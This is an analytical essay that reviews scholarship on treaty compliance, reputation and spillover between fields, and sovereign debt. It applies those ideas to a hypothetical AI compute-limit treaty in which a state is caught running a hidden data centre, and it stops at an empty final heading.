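# Does breaking one treaty cost a state its credibility in others? The evidence, and what it means for an AI treaty

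## What does a state lose when it is caught breaking a treaty?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, but no world government enforces it. States still keep most of their treaties, and scholars of international relations and international law have long attributed this partly to reputation. A government that breaks one agreement may find others less willing to deal with it afterwards. If that is right, a state that breaks a treaty can lose far more than the treaty itself, because distrust may spread to trade, alliances and other fields in which it had kept its promises. Scholars disagree about how often this happens. The answer matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because anyone who proposes that rival powers limit their AI development has to explain why they wouldn't cheat.

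Suppose two powers sign a treaty limiting how much computation each may use to train AI models, and each admits inspectors to its data centres. The inspectors later find a data centre that one power, the violator, had hidden, and in it a training run far above the limit. The violator is halfway through negotiating a trade agreement with a neighbour, borrows abroad, and has allies. The other power, the injured one, publishes the inspectors' evidence.

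### Four kinds of loss

If the treaty ends, the violator loses the benefits it presumably signed for, such as relief from the expense of a race or some assurance that its rival was not about to pull ahead. How much that hurts depends on how much the violator valued those benefits, and the states most likely to cheat are often the ones that valued them least. Downs and Jones (2002) explain why in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*. The burden of complying with any agreement rises and falls, and a state that gains only slightly more from an agreement than it gives up will defect after a small increase in that burden.

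Retaliation is a direct response by the injured party. In the example, the injured power stops observing the limit and starts large training runs of its own. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman wrote the fullest account of reputation in this field, *How International Law Works* (2008). According to *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford 2011), he distinguishes two kinds of response. "Reciprocity" means answering a breach with a breach, and "retaliation" means a punishment that also harms the punisher. Here "retaliation" covers both, as long as the response stays in the field of the broken treaty.

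A linkage penalty is a punishment in a different field from the violation. For example, the injured power might put a tariff on the violator's steel until the hidden data centre shuts. It chooses steel because the tariff will hurt the violator, not because it doubts that the violator's steelmakers will deliver what they promised.

The remaining loss is reputational cost, the cooperation a state loses because others trust it less. The neighbour reads about the data centre and wonders whether the violator will honour a trade agreement either, so it asks for stricter terms or lets the talks lapse. Reputational cost is called spillover when it arises in a different field from the violation, as it does here.

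A linkage penalty and a spillover look much alike, since trade falls in both cases. But the injured power can lift a tariff as part of a bargain, while the neighbour's doubts will last until something changes its mind. Confusing reputation with retaliation also leads to bad policy. Downs and Jones complain that researchers regularly credit reputation with any cooperation they find among states that lack a common enforcer. Publicising violations to the wider world is the natural way to strengthen reputation, but it would achieve nothing if states were cooperating because they feared the victim's response.

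### After detection

Once inspectors have reported a violation, the relevant rule in international law is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties begin, operate and end (text in FCDO, 1980). The article applies to a "material breach", which means either repudiating a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. A secret training run far above the limit would clearly violate such a provision.

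If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may terminate it, or suspend it in whole or in part. With more parties the rules are tighter:

- The other parties may together suspend or end the treaty, either towards the violator alone or among all of them, but only if they are unanimous.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". A limit on AI training looks like such a treaty, since each party holds back only because the others do.

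Article 65 also requires the injured party to notify the others and then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If any of them objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Three months is a long time to wait while a rival trains a model, so an injured power would surely plead urgency. The drafters of an AI treaty could also write quicker rules, which Article 60 would leave in place.

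All of these remedies apply only to the broken treaty. Article 60 gives neither the neighbour nor the injured power grounds for suspending some other agreement with the violator. Article 73 leaves the wider question of a state's responsibility for wrongdoing to other law. Under Article 70, termination frees both sides from any further duty to perform the treaty, so the injured power may now do openly what the violator had been doing in secret. Both could then go back to racing to develop AI.

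When governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, most of the debate was about how to detect a secret one. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised the problem of how to punish a violator once it was caught. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) argues that a violator will accept the risk of detection unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. It considers four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

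The better-known version is Iklé's article "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) examines its argument in detail. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought political and economic sanctions had some role, but would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also doubted that the injured country would keep them up, since its long-term policies might matter more to it than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded. He thought such sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

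Military measures that merely restore the situation before the treaty do little to deter cheating. A state that cheats gains if it isn't caught, and if it is caught, it is no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. Iklé summed up the cheat's view of the bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country therefore had to go beyond restoration and be visibly ready to spend more on defence than before and to risk a sharper military competition, so that the violator might end up worse off in the long run even if it gained at first.

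A return to racing is restoration in Iklé's sense, and an AI treaty seems to make the problem he identified worse in two ways. First, the violator keeps what it learned in the hidden data centre, and perhaps the trained model too, so it may end up slightly better off despite being caught. Second, Iklé's remedy assumes that the injured country has some effort in reserve, but a government that would race as fast as it can anyway cannot threaten to go faster.

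His slogan is incomplete. "Even" compares the violator's position with a world that never had a treaty, but a government deciding whether to cheat already has a working treaty, and if it values that treaty, the collapse is a real loss. The slogan fits best when the violator cares little for the treaty or expects it to fail anyway. In those cases nothing within the treaty will deter it, and any further punishment has to come from outside. Whether that punishment could be large enough to deter cheating depends on how much the state would gain and how likely it is to be caught, a calculation that comes later.

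### Punishment from outside the treaty

Linkage penalties are the obvious candidate for what a violator loses, but the state that imposes them also suffers losses. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, models this as a game with three players: a violator, a powerful state that might impose sanctions, and a third state that represents the rest of the world. If the powerful state ignores the violation, it suffers a harm *v*. If it imposes sanctions, it suffers a material loss *m*, plus a political loss *p* if the third state opposes the sanctions as bullying. So it never imposes sanctions when *v* is smaller than *m*. When *v* is larger than *m*, it imposes them if it can count on the third state's support, and without that support it does so only if *v* is greater than *m* + *p*.

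In the running example, *m* is what the steel tariff costs the injured power's own manufacturers. Thompson's payoffs also assume that a state which imposes sanctions no longer suffers *v*, because the sanctions put the violation right. That is reasonable while the treaty can still be saved. Once both sides are racing, a steel tariff will not undo the training run, so the injured power has less reason to accept *m*. The remaining benefit is the warning to others, which Thompson thinks can be considerable because punishing one violation protects the rule against later ones. He is more hopeful about enforcement than Guzman is.

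Other states may not care much either, and they rarely act against cheating that does not endanger them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states showed as little interest in doing the same with Iraq.

Reputational damage avoids much of this. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) explains that Guzman put so much weight on reputation because a state loses nothing by lowering its opinion of a violator. The neighbour in the example needs no coalition or vote to act in its own interest on what it has learned about the violator. The damage can also outlast the treaty and affect the violator's dealings in areas that the race does not touch. This makes it one of the few penalties that could still hurt a violator when an agreement's collapse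 leaves both sides racing.

The prospect of a damaged reputation may not deter cheating much, for three reasons. First, other states have to believe the evidence. Roberts notes that many American allies stopped trusting Washington's claims about violations after the Reagan administration failed to substantiate its charge that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Second, acting on a lower opinion of the cheater may hurt other states too, because a state that drops a profitable trade agreement gives up its own share of the profit. Third, Brewster adds that governments, rather than states, decide whether to cheat. A leader who expects to leave office in two years has little reason to consider the agreements the country will miss out on in ten.

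Brewster also objects that shutting out a violator defeats the purpose of a treaty that needs wide participation to work. Members of a climate agreement would be unlikely to exclude a country that missed its emissions target, because they need its participation to limit warming. The same applies to a second AI treaty after the first has failed, since excluding the violator would leave out one of the two powers that matter. The injured power could insist on tougher inspections but could not credibly refuse to deal. Much of any harm to the violator from a damaged reputation would therefore have to come in other fields, if distrust spreads that far.

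Blandford argues that the usual estimates are too low because they count only lost treaties. On his reading of twentieth-century history, states that violated security commitments have also faced hostile alliances, rivals that armed faster, and the loss of informal favours such as votes at the United Nations or permission to fly over another country's territory. Only the lost favours are clearly a reduction in cooperation. States form hostile alliances and arm faster out of fear, and a giant secret data centre might frighten them even if no treaty had banned it. Blandford accepts that weapons cause alarm by themselves, but claims that the violation adds to it, because it shows that the state does not intend to keep to limits it had accepted and gives other states a clear line around which to coordinate.

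### Reliability and resolve

A state caught breaking a treaty risks its reputation for reliability, meaning how well others expect it to keep treaties in the future, given its past conduct. This is narrower than a reputation for being a good member of the international community. Brewster points out that a state can have an excellent record of keeping its obligations and still draw criticism for declining to take on new ones, such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

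A reputation for resolve, meaning a willingness to fight or stand firm, is separate from a reputation for reliability, and one can rise while the other falls. The violator in the example has damaged its reputation for reliability, but rivals may conclude that it will go to great lengths to lead in AI. If the injured power lets the matter drop, it keeps its reputation for reliability because it broke nothing, but others may decide that it gives way under pressure. According to Thompson, Guzman acknowledged that wanting to look tough can outweigh the value of a reputation for compliance and lead a state to break its commitments.

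Most research on reputation in international security is about resolve. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, call the field "rather myopically oriented" towards it. Early theory had a similar focus. According to Downs and Jones, most early economic models of reputation dealt with a monopolist that fights off one small competitor to scare away the next, and the work connecting reputation to reliable cooperation came later.

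Research on resolve does contain some strong results. Several case studies had found little sign that leaders judge opponents by their past retreats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) replied in *Revisiting Reputation* with data on 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to actual fighting. After they allowed for how many disputes each country got into, a country that had yielded without using force the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not done so in ten years. When they left out challenges by the state to which the country had yielded, the increase fell from over 100 percent to about 60 percent, so onlookers seem to have drawn lessons too.

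These figures do not show how much a state loses by breaking a treaty, because the study counts new military challenges, while a treaty violator worries that partners will stay away. Observers also learn different things in the two cases. They learn from a retreat how much a state will suffer over a given stake, and from a hidden data centre how far they can trust it to keep a promise when doing so becomes burdensome. The audience's incentives differ too. A challenger can gain by acting on its belief that an opponent is weak, whereas a partner that refuses a doubtful deal avoids being cheated but gives up whatever the deal would have brought. States might therefore react more mildly to unreliability than to weakness, but only evidence about treaties can settle that.

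Even a reputation for resolve did not carry over equally to every kind of dispute. A country that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so in ten years. Backing down over other issues had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect fell just short of statistical significance.

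## Why might breaking one treaty damage a state's other agreements?

The neighbour negotiating a trade agreement has no stake in the AI treaty. It will change its terms only if the hidden data centre is evidence of how the violator behaves over trade. The traditional view, as Downs and Jones call it, is that a state has one reputation for keeping agreements, and that breaking any treaty lowers that reputation with every present and future partner. Downs and Jones found no detailed justification of this view in the literature. Its best-known proponents do each describe a mechanism, but they describe different ones.

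### Where a general reputation could come from

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) compares promises between governments to the sale of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is a bad one and the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer less for every car and some worthwhile sales never happen. Similarly, a government knows better than its partners whether it means to keep a treaty, and partners who can't tell will put less value on whatever it offers. Its record is some of the best evidence they have, so a good record helps it reach agreements.

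Keohane also asks why a selfish government would keep a treaty when it could gain by breaking it. One reason is fear of a linkage penalty, meaning retaliation on another issue. A government that puts illegal quotas on imported nuts and bolts may find foreign markets closed to its semiconductors, and trouble in one field can spread to others in which the same governments cooperate. Keohane thought such punishment unreliable. It hurts the government that imposes it, and a violation that harms many countries a little gives none of them much reason to act. When he wrote, members of GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, had used its retaliation provisions only once.

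Keohane thought, as Guzman later did, that reputation partly solves this problem. For it to work, governments must expect to make more agreements, watch each other, and judge new offers by past compliance. It fails if the violation stays secret. Keohane compares governments with the members of stateless societies, who gossip about how someone has behaved in particular roles and use this to judge the whole person. On the general-reputation view, governments similarly judge a state's overall reliability by its conduct under particular agreements. But the members of those small communities deal with each other constantly, whereas a trade ministry may know very little about how another country runs its data centres.

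The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes put more weight on membership of international organisations. In *On Compliance* (1993), they assume that states tend to keep their treaties, because governments lack the time to recalculate every commitment, officials follow established rules by habit, and a treaty normally reflects the interests of the states that negotiated it. *The New Sovereignty* (1995), their later book, adds that a state now needs to be a member in good standing of the organisations through which countries manage their common affairs. A state that breaks a commitment risks both its reputation as a partner and the benefits of membership. The damage can spread because states meet one another in many such organisations.

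Chayes and Chayes also think that most violations are not deliberate decisions to cheat. If so, partners should learn little from an ordinary lapse, since a reliable state might have had the same accident. They could learn more from a hidden data centre. Chayes and Chayes argue that anyone in a government who proposes an outright violation has to overcome a strong presumption in favour of following the rule, so partners could reasonably infer that somebody senior had argued for cheating and won.

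Guzman gives the most explicit reason for expecting distrust to spread. He argues that keeping a treaty often means giving something up now for the sake of later cooperation, so a state that breaks one probably cares less about the future than its partners had thought. That would make it a worse partner in trade or security too. According to Brewster, Guzman's *How International Law Works* compares reputational damage to ripples on a lake, which are largest at the point of impact and shrink with distance. This claim is weaker than the traditional view, but in an earlier essay, *Reputation and International Law* (2006), Guzman also calls a complete separation between fields implausible.

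### What a partner learns from one violation

A numerical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose states are either reliable or unreliable, and nobody can tell which are which. Reliable states keep any given treaty with probability 0.95, and unreliable states with probability 0.5. Before the inspectors' report, the neighbour puts the probability that the violator is reliable at 0.8, so the probability it gives to the violator keeping a treaty is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

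Of 100 states like this one, 80 would be reliable and 20 unreliable. Four of the reliable states (5 percent of 80) would break the treaty, and so would ten of the unreliable ones (half of 20). Only four of these 14 violators are reliable, so when a state is caught in a violation, the probability that it is reliable falls from 0.8 to 4/14, or about 0.29. The neighbour then puts the probability that it will comply with the next treaty at 0.29 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

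Keeping a treaty changes opinion less than breaking one does. If the state had kept the treaty, expected compliance would have risen only from 0.86 to 0.90. After the violation, it would have to keep four treaties in a row to get back above 0.86. That may be difficult, because partners who refuse to sign give it no chance to show that it would comply.

The drop of 0.23 is close to the largest that these compliance rates can produce, because the neighbour started out fairly confident but not certain. The drop would be smaller for a state with a long clean record or an already bad reputation. If the neighbour had been 99 percent sure that the state was reliable, expected compliance would have fallen only from 0.95 to 0.91. If it had given the state a 20 percent chance of being reliable, expected compliance would have fallen from 0.59 to 0.51.

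This reasoning assumes that the same trait determines whether a state complies with each of its treaties. The neighbour uses a violation of the AI treaty to judge the state's type, then uses that type to predict its conduct in trade. If a state's reasons for hiding a data centre are unrelated to its reasons for cheating on tariffs, expected compliance with the trade agreement stays at 0.86. If the neighbour thinks there is an even chance that one trait determines both, expected compliance falls by about 0.12, half as much as it would if the neighbour were certain.

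How much a state's conduct changes its reputation also depends on how tempted it was to break the treaty. In a simple model in Guzman's 2006 essay, others expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as the temptation is no greater than *X*, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level, *Y*. Below *Y*, both kinds of state comply, so others learn nothing about which kind a state is. Guzman gives the example of a promise between Iceland and Lesotho not to invade each other, which would earn neither of them any credit. Above *X*, everyone expects a violation, so a violation does no damage to the state's reputation. Others can tell the two kinds of state apart only when the temptation is between *Y* and *X*, where they expect one to comply and the other to violate.

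For an AI treaty, that upper threshold could be a serious problem. Suppose other governments believe the chance to lead in AI is so tempting that even reliable states would resist it only 20 percent of the time, and unreliable ones 10 percent. A violation then lowers the probability that the state is reliable only from 0.8 to 0.78, and expected compliance with an ordinary treaty from 0.86 to 0.85, because other governments think any state might have done the same. Reputation may therefore give the least protection to a treaty that is very tempting to break, even if a state's reputation carries over fully from one treaty to another.

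### Adding up the cost

A fall in expected compliance hurts the violator only when partners act on it. The total reputational cost, *C*, is a sum over its other agreements and over the years after the violation:

*C* = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵗ × Δpᵢₜ × kᵢ × Vᵢₜ

- *i* stands for each other agreement, including those the violator still hoped to sign, and *t* for each year.
- Δ*p* is the fall in the compliance that partners expect.
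- *k* is the share of cooperation that partners withhold, relative to that fall. If *k* is 0.5, a fall of 0.2 leads them to withhold 10 percent.
- *V* is the yearly value of full cooperation to the violator, beyond what it could get in some other way.
- δ is the discount factor, the weight the violator's government gives to next year compared with this one.

In an invented example that shows which terms matter, a trade agreement is worth $10 billion a year to the violator, *k* is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. A fall of 0.23 then costs $1.15 billion in one year before discounting, and about $6.7 billion over ten years if the distrust never fades. If the violator keeps one treaty a year in full view of its partners, and only the shortfall below 0.86 counts as a loss, the total is about $2.2 billion. A government that looks only two years ahead, as Brewster warns that many do, would count a loss of about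 $2 billion even if the distrust is permanent.

The number of agreements counted matters more than any of this. With twenty agreements like this one, permanent distrust would cost the state about $135 billion over the ten years. If distrust is limited to the field of the broken treaty, the state loses nothing on most of those agreements.

Even if a state had a single reputation across all its agreements, breaking one would not put every other agreement at risk. If a state would keep its promise out of self-interest, as in an agreement on which radio frequencies aircraft use, its type makes no difference and Δ*p* is close to zero. Partners can also protect themselves with inspections or payment in advance, which lowers *k*. Agreements are vulnerable when a partner has to act first and trust the violator to do its part later.

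### Lenders and workers

Economists have worked out the logic of spillover most precisely for sovereign debt, the money that governments borrow. A court can force a company to hand over assets to its creditors but has much less power over a foreign government, so it is not obvious why governments repay. In 1981 Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz argued that they repay to protect their reputation as borrowers. Countries borrow in bad years and repay in good ones, so a country that defaulted would lose access to credit when it next needed it.

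Bulow and Rogoff proved in *Sovereign Debt* (1988) that the threat of losing future loans cannot support any lending if the defaulter can still save and buy insurance abroad. Suppose lenders will let a country owe at most $100 billion, at 5 percent interest, and it has reached that limit. In a good year it pays $5 billion in interest and $20 billion of the principal. The next year is bad, so it borrows the $20 billion back, pays $4 billion in interest on the remaining $80 billion, and has $16 billion to spend. If it defaults in the good year instead, it can keep $5 billion of the $25 billion it would have paid and put the other $20 billion in a foreign bank at 5 percent interest. In the bad year it withdraws $21 billion, so it is $5 billion better off each year.

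Their proof also covers countries that don't know when the bad years will come. Such a country can pay in advance for a contract that pays out when its income is low, using money it would otherwise have sent to its lenders. Whatever the debt limit, at some point the country does better by defaulting and insuring itself. Lenders foresee this and refuse to lend up to that limit, but the same reasoning applies to every lower limit, so they lend nothing. In the cost formula, *V* is zero for the lending relationship because the country can replace what its lenders provided.

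Bulow and Rogoff noted that a default might damage a country's reputation beyond lending, in which case the amount it could borrow would depend on how much that wider damage hurt the country. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe modeled this idea in their 1998 article *Models of Sovereign Debt: Partial versus General Reputations*. A partial reputation affects only one of a government's relationships, while a general reputation affects all of them.

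In Cole and Kehoe's model, as Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009) explain in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, governments are either "honest" and always repay, or "normal" and sometimes don't. Lenders can't tell which kind they face. If the government deals only with lenders and the relationship lasts long enough, Bulow and Rogoff's result holds and lending collapses. Cole and Kehoe then add another group, such as workers, who also don't know the government's type and who watch how it treats its lenders. A default shows the workers that the government is not honest, so they trust it less from then on, even if it can replace its lenders with a foreign bank account.

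A normal government may therefore repay to look honest to its workers. Suppose it owes $10 billion and could replace everything its lenders do for it. If losing the workers' trust would cost it $3 billion a year forever, starting next year, that loss is worth $27 billion today at a discount factor of 0.9. This is more than the debt, so the government repays. If the trust were worth only $1 billion a year, the loss would be $9 billion and the government would default.

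In the AI example, racing corresponds to the bank account and the neighbour to the workers. A state that breaks the treaty can replace some of the treaty's benefits by racing, but a larger AI model will not quickly make up for a neighbour's refusal to trade.

Cole and Kehoe's model shows that spillover can sustain repayment, but not that it does so in practice. Under other assumptions, lending can survive without any spillover. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, describe one model in which foreign banks can't be relied on to honour a defaulter's deposits either, and another in which banks protect their established lending relationships by refusing to sell the defaulter insurance. Cole and Kehoe also build the disputed point into their definition of honesty. They assume that a government that is honest with lenders is also honest with workers, so one default shows both groups that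 it is dishonest. This inference is harsher than the one in the treaty example, where even reliable states break 5 percent of their treaties.

A government's type may also change. *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, by Amador and Phelan, models a government that switches between a type that cannot default and a type that defaults when it chooses. The second type imitates the first when borrowing and reveals itself only by defaulting, so years of good behaviour may be weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. But a violator can also regain trust, because its type may have changed since the violation. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that the violator's type would be redrawn, with the original 80 percent chance of being reliable, the fall of 0.23 would shrink to about 0.08 after ten years, even without new evidence of good conduct.

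How fast the damage fades would then depend on who partners think has the trait the breach revealed. Brewster's example is the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. If other governments blamed that administration, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. Repair would take longer if they blamed the voters who had supported such policies, and longer still if they blamed a constitution that gives presidents wide discretion in wartime. Similarly, if a state hid a data centre in breach of an AI treaty and its partners blamed one leader, a change of leader might be enough to repair the damage.

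### What would confirm or refute the view

If a single trait determines how reliably a state keeps all its treaties, states that break agreements in one field should also break them more often in others. Downs and Jones point out that such a trait should produce fairly uniform rates of compliance across treaties, but actual rates differ a good deal. That difference alone doesn't refute the view, since some treaties are harder to keep than others. A better test would compare states that face similar temptations and see whether the same ones are repeatedly unreliable.

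Even counting violations is hard. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone can establish a general rate of compliance from data. They ask how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

The behaviour of partners is more direct evidence. If a public violation damages a state's wider credibility, states that the violation did not injure should offer it fewer agreements or stricter terms in unrelated fields than they offer similar states that kept their word. Looking only at uninjured states helps to exclude retaliation. Some of them might still join sanctions, so it also matters whether they relent as soon as the violator makes a concession or wait for evidence that it has become more reliable.

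Other states should also react more strongly the more they learn from a violation about the state that committed it. They should react more to a deliberate and surprising violation than to one that a civil war made unavoidable or that everyone had expected. Their reaction should be stronger in agreements that depend on trust than in self-enforcing ones. If uninjured partners carried on as before after a deliberate and surprising violation, even in agreements that depended heavily on trust, that would be strong evidence against a general reputation.

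Researchers have to predict in advance how much trust a violation will lose a state, and in which agreements. Brewster's example is the American decision in 2002 to raise steel tariffs in violation of World Trade Organization rules. She argues that Guzman's theory could fit either a lasting loss of trust in all American commitments or a slight loss confined to trade in politically sensitive goods such as steel and textiles. A government therefore can't use the theory to predict how much a violation would damage its other agreements.

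## Why might the damage stay within one field?

Downs and Jones think that the neighbour, after reading the inspectors' report, could decide never to believe the violator about AI again but would usually still sign the trade agreement on the terms it had planned, and would be right to. They compare the violator to a teenager who says he is an expert programmer and then can't build the website you hired him to build. If he has just moved to the area, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and drop the idea of paying him to look after your house while you are abroad. If you have known him since he was a child and he has always done his jobs properly, you conclude that he overrates his programming, and you still hire him to look after the house. Most states have dealt with each other for a long time, so Downs and Jones expect them to draw the narrower conclusion.

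### Shocks and stakes

Downs and Jones start from the changing burden of keeping a treaty, which can come to outweigh what a state gains from it. They take the causes of these changes from Chayes and Chayes: vague treaty language, a government's limited capacity to do what it promised, and social or economic changes that the drafters did not foresee. These causes do not affect every treaty alike. American border officials have to do far more than Swiss ones to enforce the convention on trade in endangered species. A mild recession might affect a state's respect for human rights, its debt payments, and its compliance with a pesticide agreement in different ways.

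When a state breaks one agreement, a partner in another should therefore trust it less only if the same kind of shock could affect their agreement and the state values that agreement no more than the one it broke. Over time, a state acquires separate reputations in different fields, and even for different treaties within one field.

In a hypothetical case, a state gains 60 a year from a fishing treaty and 90 a year from a trade treaty. The yearly cost of complying with each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The state breaks a treaty when complying costs more than it gains, so it breaks the fishing treaty in 40 percent of years and the trade treaty in 10 percent. If the two costs are unrelated, the risk of a trade violation stays at 10 percent even after a fishing violation. If the costs rise and fall together, for instance because recessions raise both, any year bad enough to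 break the trade treaty will also break the fishing treaty, so a trade violation should alarm the fishing partner. The trading partner has less reason to worry about a fishing violation, because the cost may have passed 60 without reaching 90.

A breach of the fishing treaty is still a warning to the trading partner. If the state breaks the fishing treaty in 40 years out of 100, and the trade treaty only in 10 of those 40, then a fishing breach raises the risk of a trade breach that year from 10 to 25 percent. Downs and Jones treat the value a violator places on a treaty as a cut-off for whether the damage spreads to it, but it works better as a matter of degree.

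These figures also cover a single year. If the trading partner already knew what each treaty was worth to the state and how often recessions come, it would learn nothing about later years from this year's violation. A state's reputation changes only when partners learn something lasting about it that they were unsure of. That is why Downs and Jones make an exception for new states and for regimes that break sharply with the past. Partners know little about these states, so one violation can affect how partners see them in every field, and cautious partners test them on minor agreements first. The exception soon lapses in trade, where newcomers have frequent chances to show where they are reliable, but it lasts longer in security, because allies seldom have to prove their loyalty.

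How far the damage from breaking the AI treaty spreads depends largely on why the violator built the hidden data centre. If a research breakthrough suddenly made a large training run more valuable, that could also affect agreements on chips or cyber operations, but it would hardly affect tariffs on fruit. If the government feared a war, the neighbour has more to worry about, since a state preparing for war may also stop exports.

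Downs and Jones support their theory with examples but did not test it statistically. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its UN dues but paid its NATO bills, and UN staff and NATO officials each acted on the record that concerned them. The United States and its European allies confronted Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia together during their trade dispute over bananas. After a few Haitian security men turned back American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, an American official reportedly called it a blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones are confident that he did not suggest reassuring Germany that the United States would still defend it, because German officials knew that their country mattered more to Washington than Haiti did.

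These cases count against the idea that one violation destroys a state's credibility in every field. They are weaker evidence against the slight loss of trust in distant fields that Guzman describes, because such a loss would be easy to miss.

Another argument is that confining punishment to one field is more efficient. In theory, states could secure near-perfect compliance by threatening to end a treaty forever after a single violation, yet they almost never do. One explanation is that such threats are hard to believe. If a group of oil exporters abandoned their production limits to punish one member, all of them would soon do better by forgiving it and restoring the limits. Downs and Jones prefer another explanation, that members want room for an occasional violation when complying suddenly becomes more burdensome. Many members of GATT, for example, wanted weak enforcement because they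 expected to need a temporary tariff in some future recession. Punishing a violation in every field would remove that room, so Downs and Jones conclude that it would be irrational to treat a state as having a single reputation. But this reasoning covers only punishment, which states choose. If a violation teaches a neighbour something worrying about the violator, the neighbour can't choose to forget it, even if that would be more efficient.

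### Whom reputation protects

If partners pay attention to what the violator values, reputation protects strong states most. In trade deals and alliances, a state can cheat one partner and keep its commitments to the rest, and it usually values its ties with large countries most. When it cheats a small country, the large ones learn little about how it will treat them, because they know they matter more to it, but other small countries have reason to worry. When it cheats a large country, every partner it values less has reason to worry. Downs and Jones find it disconcerting that reputation gives the most protection to the states that need it least. They also expect small and developing states to suffer heavily for their own violations.

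In a treaty on carbon emissions, by contrast, a violation affects every member, so nobody can single out a weak victim, and what matters is how much the violator valued the treaty as a whole. An AI treaty is similar if its main purpose is to prevent an accident that would harm everyone. If it is mainly a bargain between two rivals, the victim is one of the strongest states in the world. The neighbour could reason that a government willing to cheat such an important partner would also cheat a smaller one under the same pressure.

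Downs and Jones also argue that violations of trade and security agreements should have wider consequences than violations of environmental or human rights treaties. Recessions disturb compliance with trade agreements and with many others, and a security crisis can disrupt trade and human rights commitments. Concern for reputation should therefore do more to secure compliance with trade and security agreements. This argument depends on how closely the burdens of complying with treaties in different fields rise and fall together, and Downs and Jones concede that nobody knows much about that. If they are right, breaking an AI treaty that both powers regard as a security agreement would damage a state's credibility in other fields more than breaking a climate agreement would.

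### Distrust or coercion?

After Iraq violated the weapons-inspection terms it had agreed with the United Nations, other states restricted its trade. Downs and Jones regard the restrictions as a linkage penalty, a punishment in one field for a violation in another, not a sign that anyone expected Iraq to break its trade contracts. States had also used sanctions against South Africa under apartheid to change conduct that no treaty covered.

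Downs and Jones distinguish coercion from distrust by looking at where a state reduces its cooperation. A distrustful state does so where another breach by the violator would hurt it most, while a state trying to coerce the violator does so where the violator will suffer most.

Suppose the neighbour buys medicines and wine from the violator, whose wine growers have a lot of political influence. If the neighbour has stopped trusting the violator, it will look for another supplier of medicines, because people could die if the violator broke the contract, but it will keep buying the wine. If it wants to force the violator to close the data centre, it will stop buying the wine but keep buying the medicines.

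Downs and Jones apply the same reasoning to China. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record. It did not also threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, and most other states made no threats at all. A government that believed China did not keep its word would have had reason to worry about those agreements too.

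The test is harder to apply when the same action would both protect the neighbour and hurt the violator. For example, if the neighbour stops selling parts for the violator's data centres, it protects itself from a customer it doubts and also hurts that customer. A state may also distrust the violator but keep buying from it because it has no other supplier.

### An exceptional prize

Downs and Jones expect the damage to stay limited because states have different reasons for complying in different fields. In Guzman's model, it could also stay limited because the temptation was so large that even reliable states would probably give in. Suppose the neighbour again starts by giving the violator an 80 percent chance of being reliable, but cheating on an AI treaty would now bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose terms on rivals. Suppose also that reliable states would cheat for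 it 90 percent of the time and unreliable ones always would. After seeing the violator cheat, the neighbour would lower its estimate only to about 78 percent.

Of 100 such states, 72 of the 80 reliable ones and all 20 unreliable ones cheat, so about 78 percent of the 92 violators are reliable. The neighbour therefore learns very little from a violation, and its estimate of the probability that the violator will keep an ordinary treaty falls only from 0.86 to about 0.85. On the trade agreement worth $10 billion a year, the violator would lose about $40 million in the first year, compared with $1.15 billion when reliable states rarely cheat.

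But a government deciding whether to cheat should also consider what it would gain by complying. Eight of the 100 states resist the prize, and all eight are reliable, so a state that visibly turned it down would raise its expected compliance from 0.86 to 0.95. Expected compliance would then be about 0.10 higher after complying than after cheating, compared with 0.27 higher for an ordinary treaty (0.90 after compliance and 0.63 after a violation). Reputation still provides a little over a third of its usual incentive, mostly as a reward for restraint.

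Other governments would give a state only part of the credit for keeping to an AI treaty's limit. Inspectors can confirm that a known data centre stays within the limit, but they can't easily prove that no hidden one exists.

Other states would also have to agree on how much the violator stood to gain. Guzman assumes in his model that they know this, which is a strong assumption for AI. A state that considers AI important but not decisive would find the hidden data centre much more surprising than a state that considers it decisive, and would lower its opinion of the violator further. The same violation could therefore greatly reduce one government's trust in the violator and barely affect another's.

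### Do governments judge by the past at all?

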